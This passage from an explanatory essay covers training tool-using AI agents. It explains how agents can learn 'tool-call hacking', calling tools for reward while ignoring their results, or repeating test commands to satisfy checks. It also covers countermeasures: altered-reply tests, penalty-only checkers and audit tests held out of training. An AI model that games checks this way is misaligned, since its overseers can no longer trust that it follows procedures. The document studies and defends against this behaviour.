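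Training might also teach an agent to perform steps only for form, and the experiment does little to settle whether it does. In the arithmetic tasks, the agent needs the tools' results to work out the answer, and correct answers earned part of the reward. A model that called the tools and ignored their results would have lost that part. In the shop, by contrast, the refund goes through and the customer is happy whether or not the agent reads the scan result. An agent that ignores the result would get the same reward for scanning as one that heeds it, unless the rule also covers what happens after a positive scan and the training includes enough positive scans.

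*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure in agents that search for information, calling it *tool-call hacking*. The agent earns its reward for well-formed calls and correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. Two signs are that it settles on a narrow set of tools whatever the question, and that its answer stays the same when someone changes the content of the tools' replies. The paper attributes the problem to rewarding agents for calling tools rather than for using what they return. It limits this claim to search tools, because the contribution of a calculator or a program is much easier to observe.

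Their remedy adds an altered-reply test to training. After each reply, the agent has to say whether the reply was helpful and cite the passages it relied on. The training program then alters those passages and rewards the agent if its judgement changes accordingly. The shop could do something similar by changing some of the scanner's replies during training and rewarding the agent only if it then holds the email back.

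Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, took precautions against the same danger in coding agents. Their reward includes points for completing each stage of a workflow, and an LLM judge assesses some of the stages. They warn that an agent could satisfy a requirement for repeated attempts at a fix by running the same test command several times. Simple programs therefore check for repeated or pointless commands and deduct points for them. These programs never add points, so an agent can't gain points by gaming them. Each stage is also worth at most half as much as the final result.

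The trained models outperformed the originals by almost 10% on average across three benchmarks, so models can be rewarded for intermediate steps and still get better results. The benchmarks measure only whether the agent completed the task, not how many empty steps remain.

Training an agent on the checker's score also makes a high score weaker evidence that the agent tends to follow procedures, because the agent may have learned only what the checker looks for. The shop could keep a few rules and altered-reply tests out of the training and use only those for its audits. It would have to replace them from time to time, because repeatedly choosing the version of the agent that does best on the hidden tests also fits the agent to those tests, though more slowly than training does.
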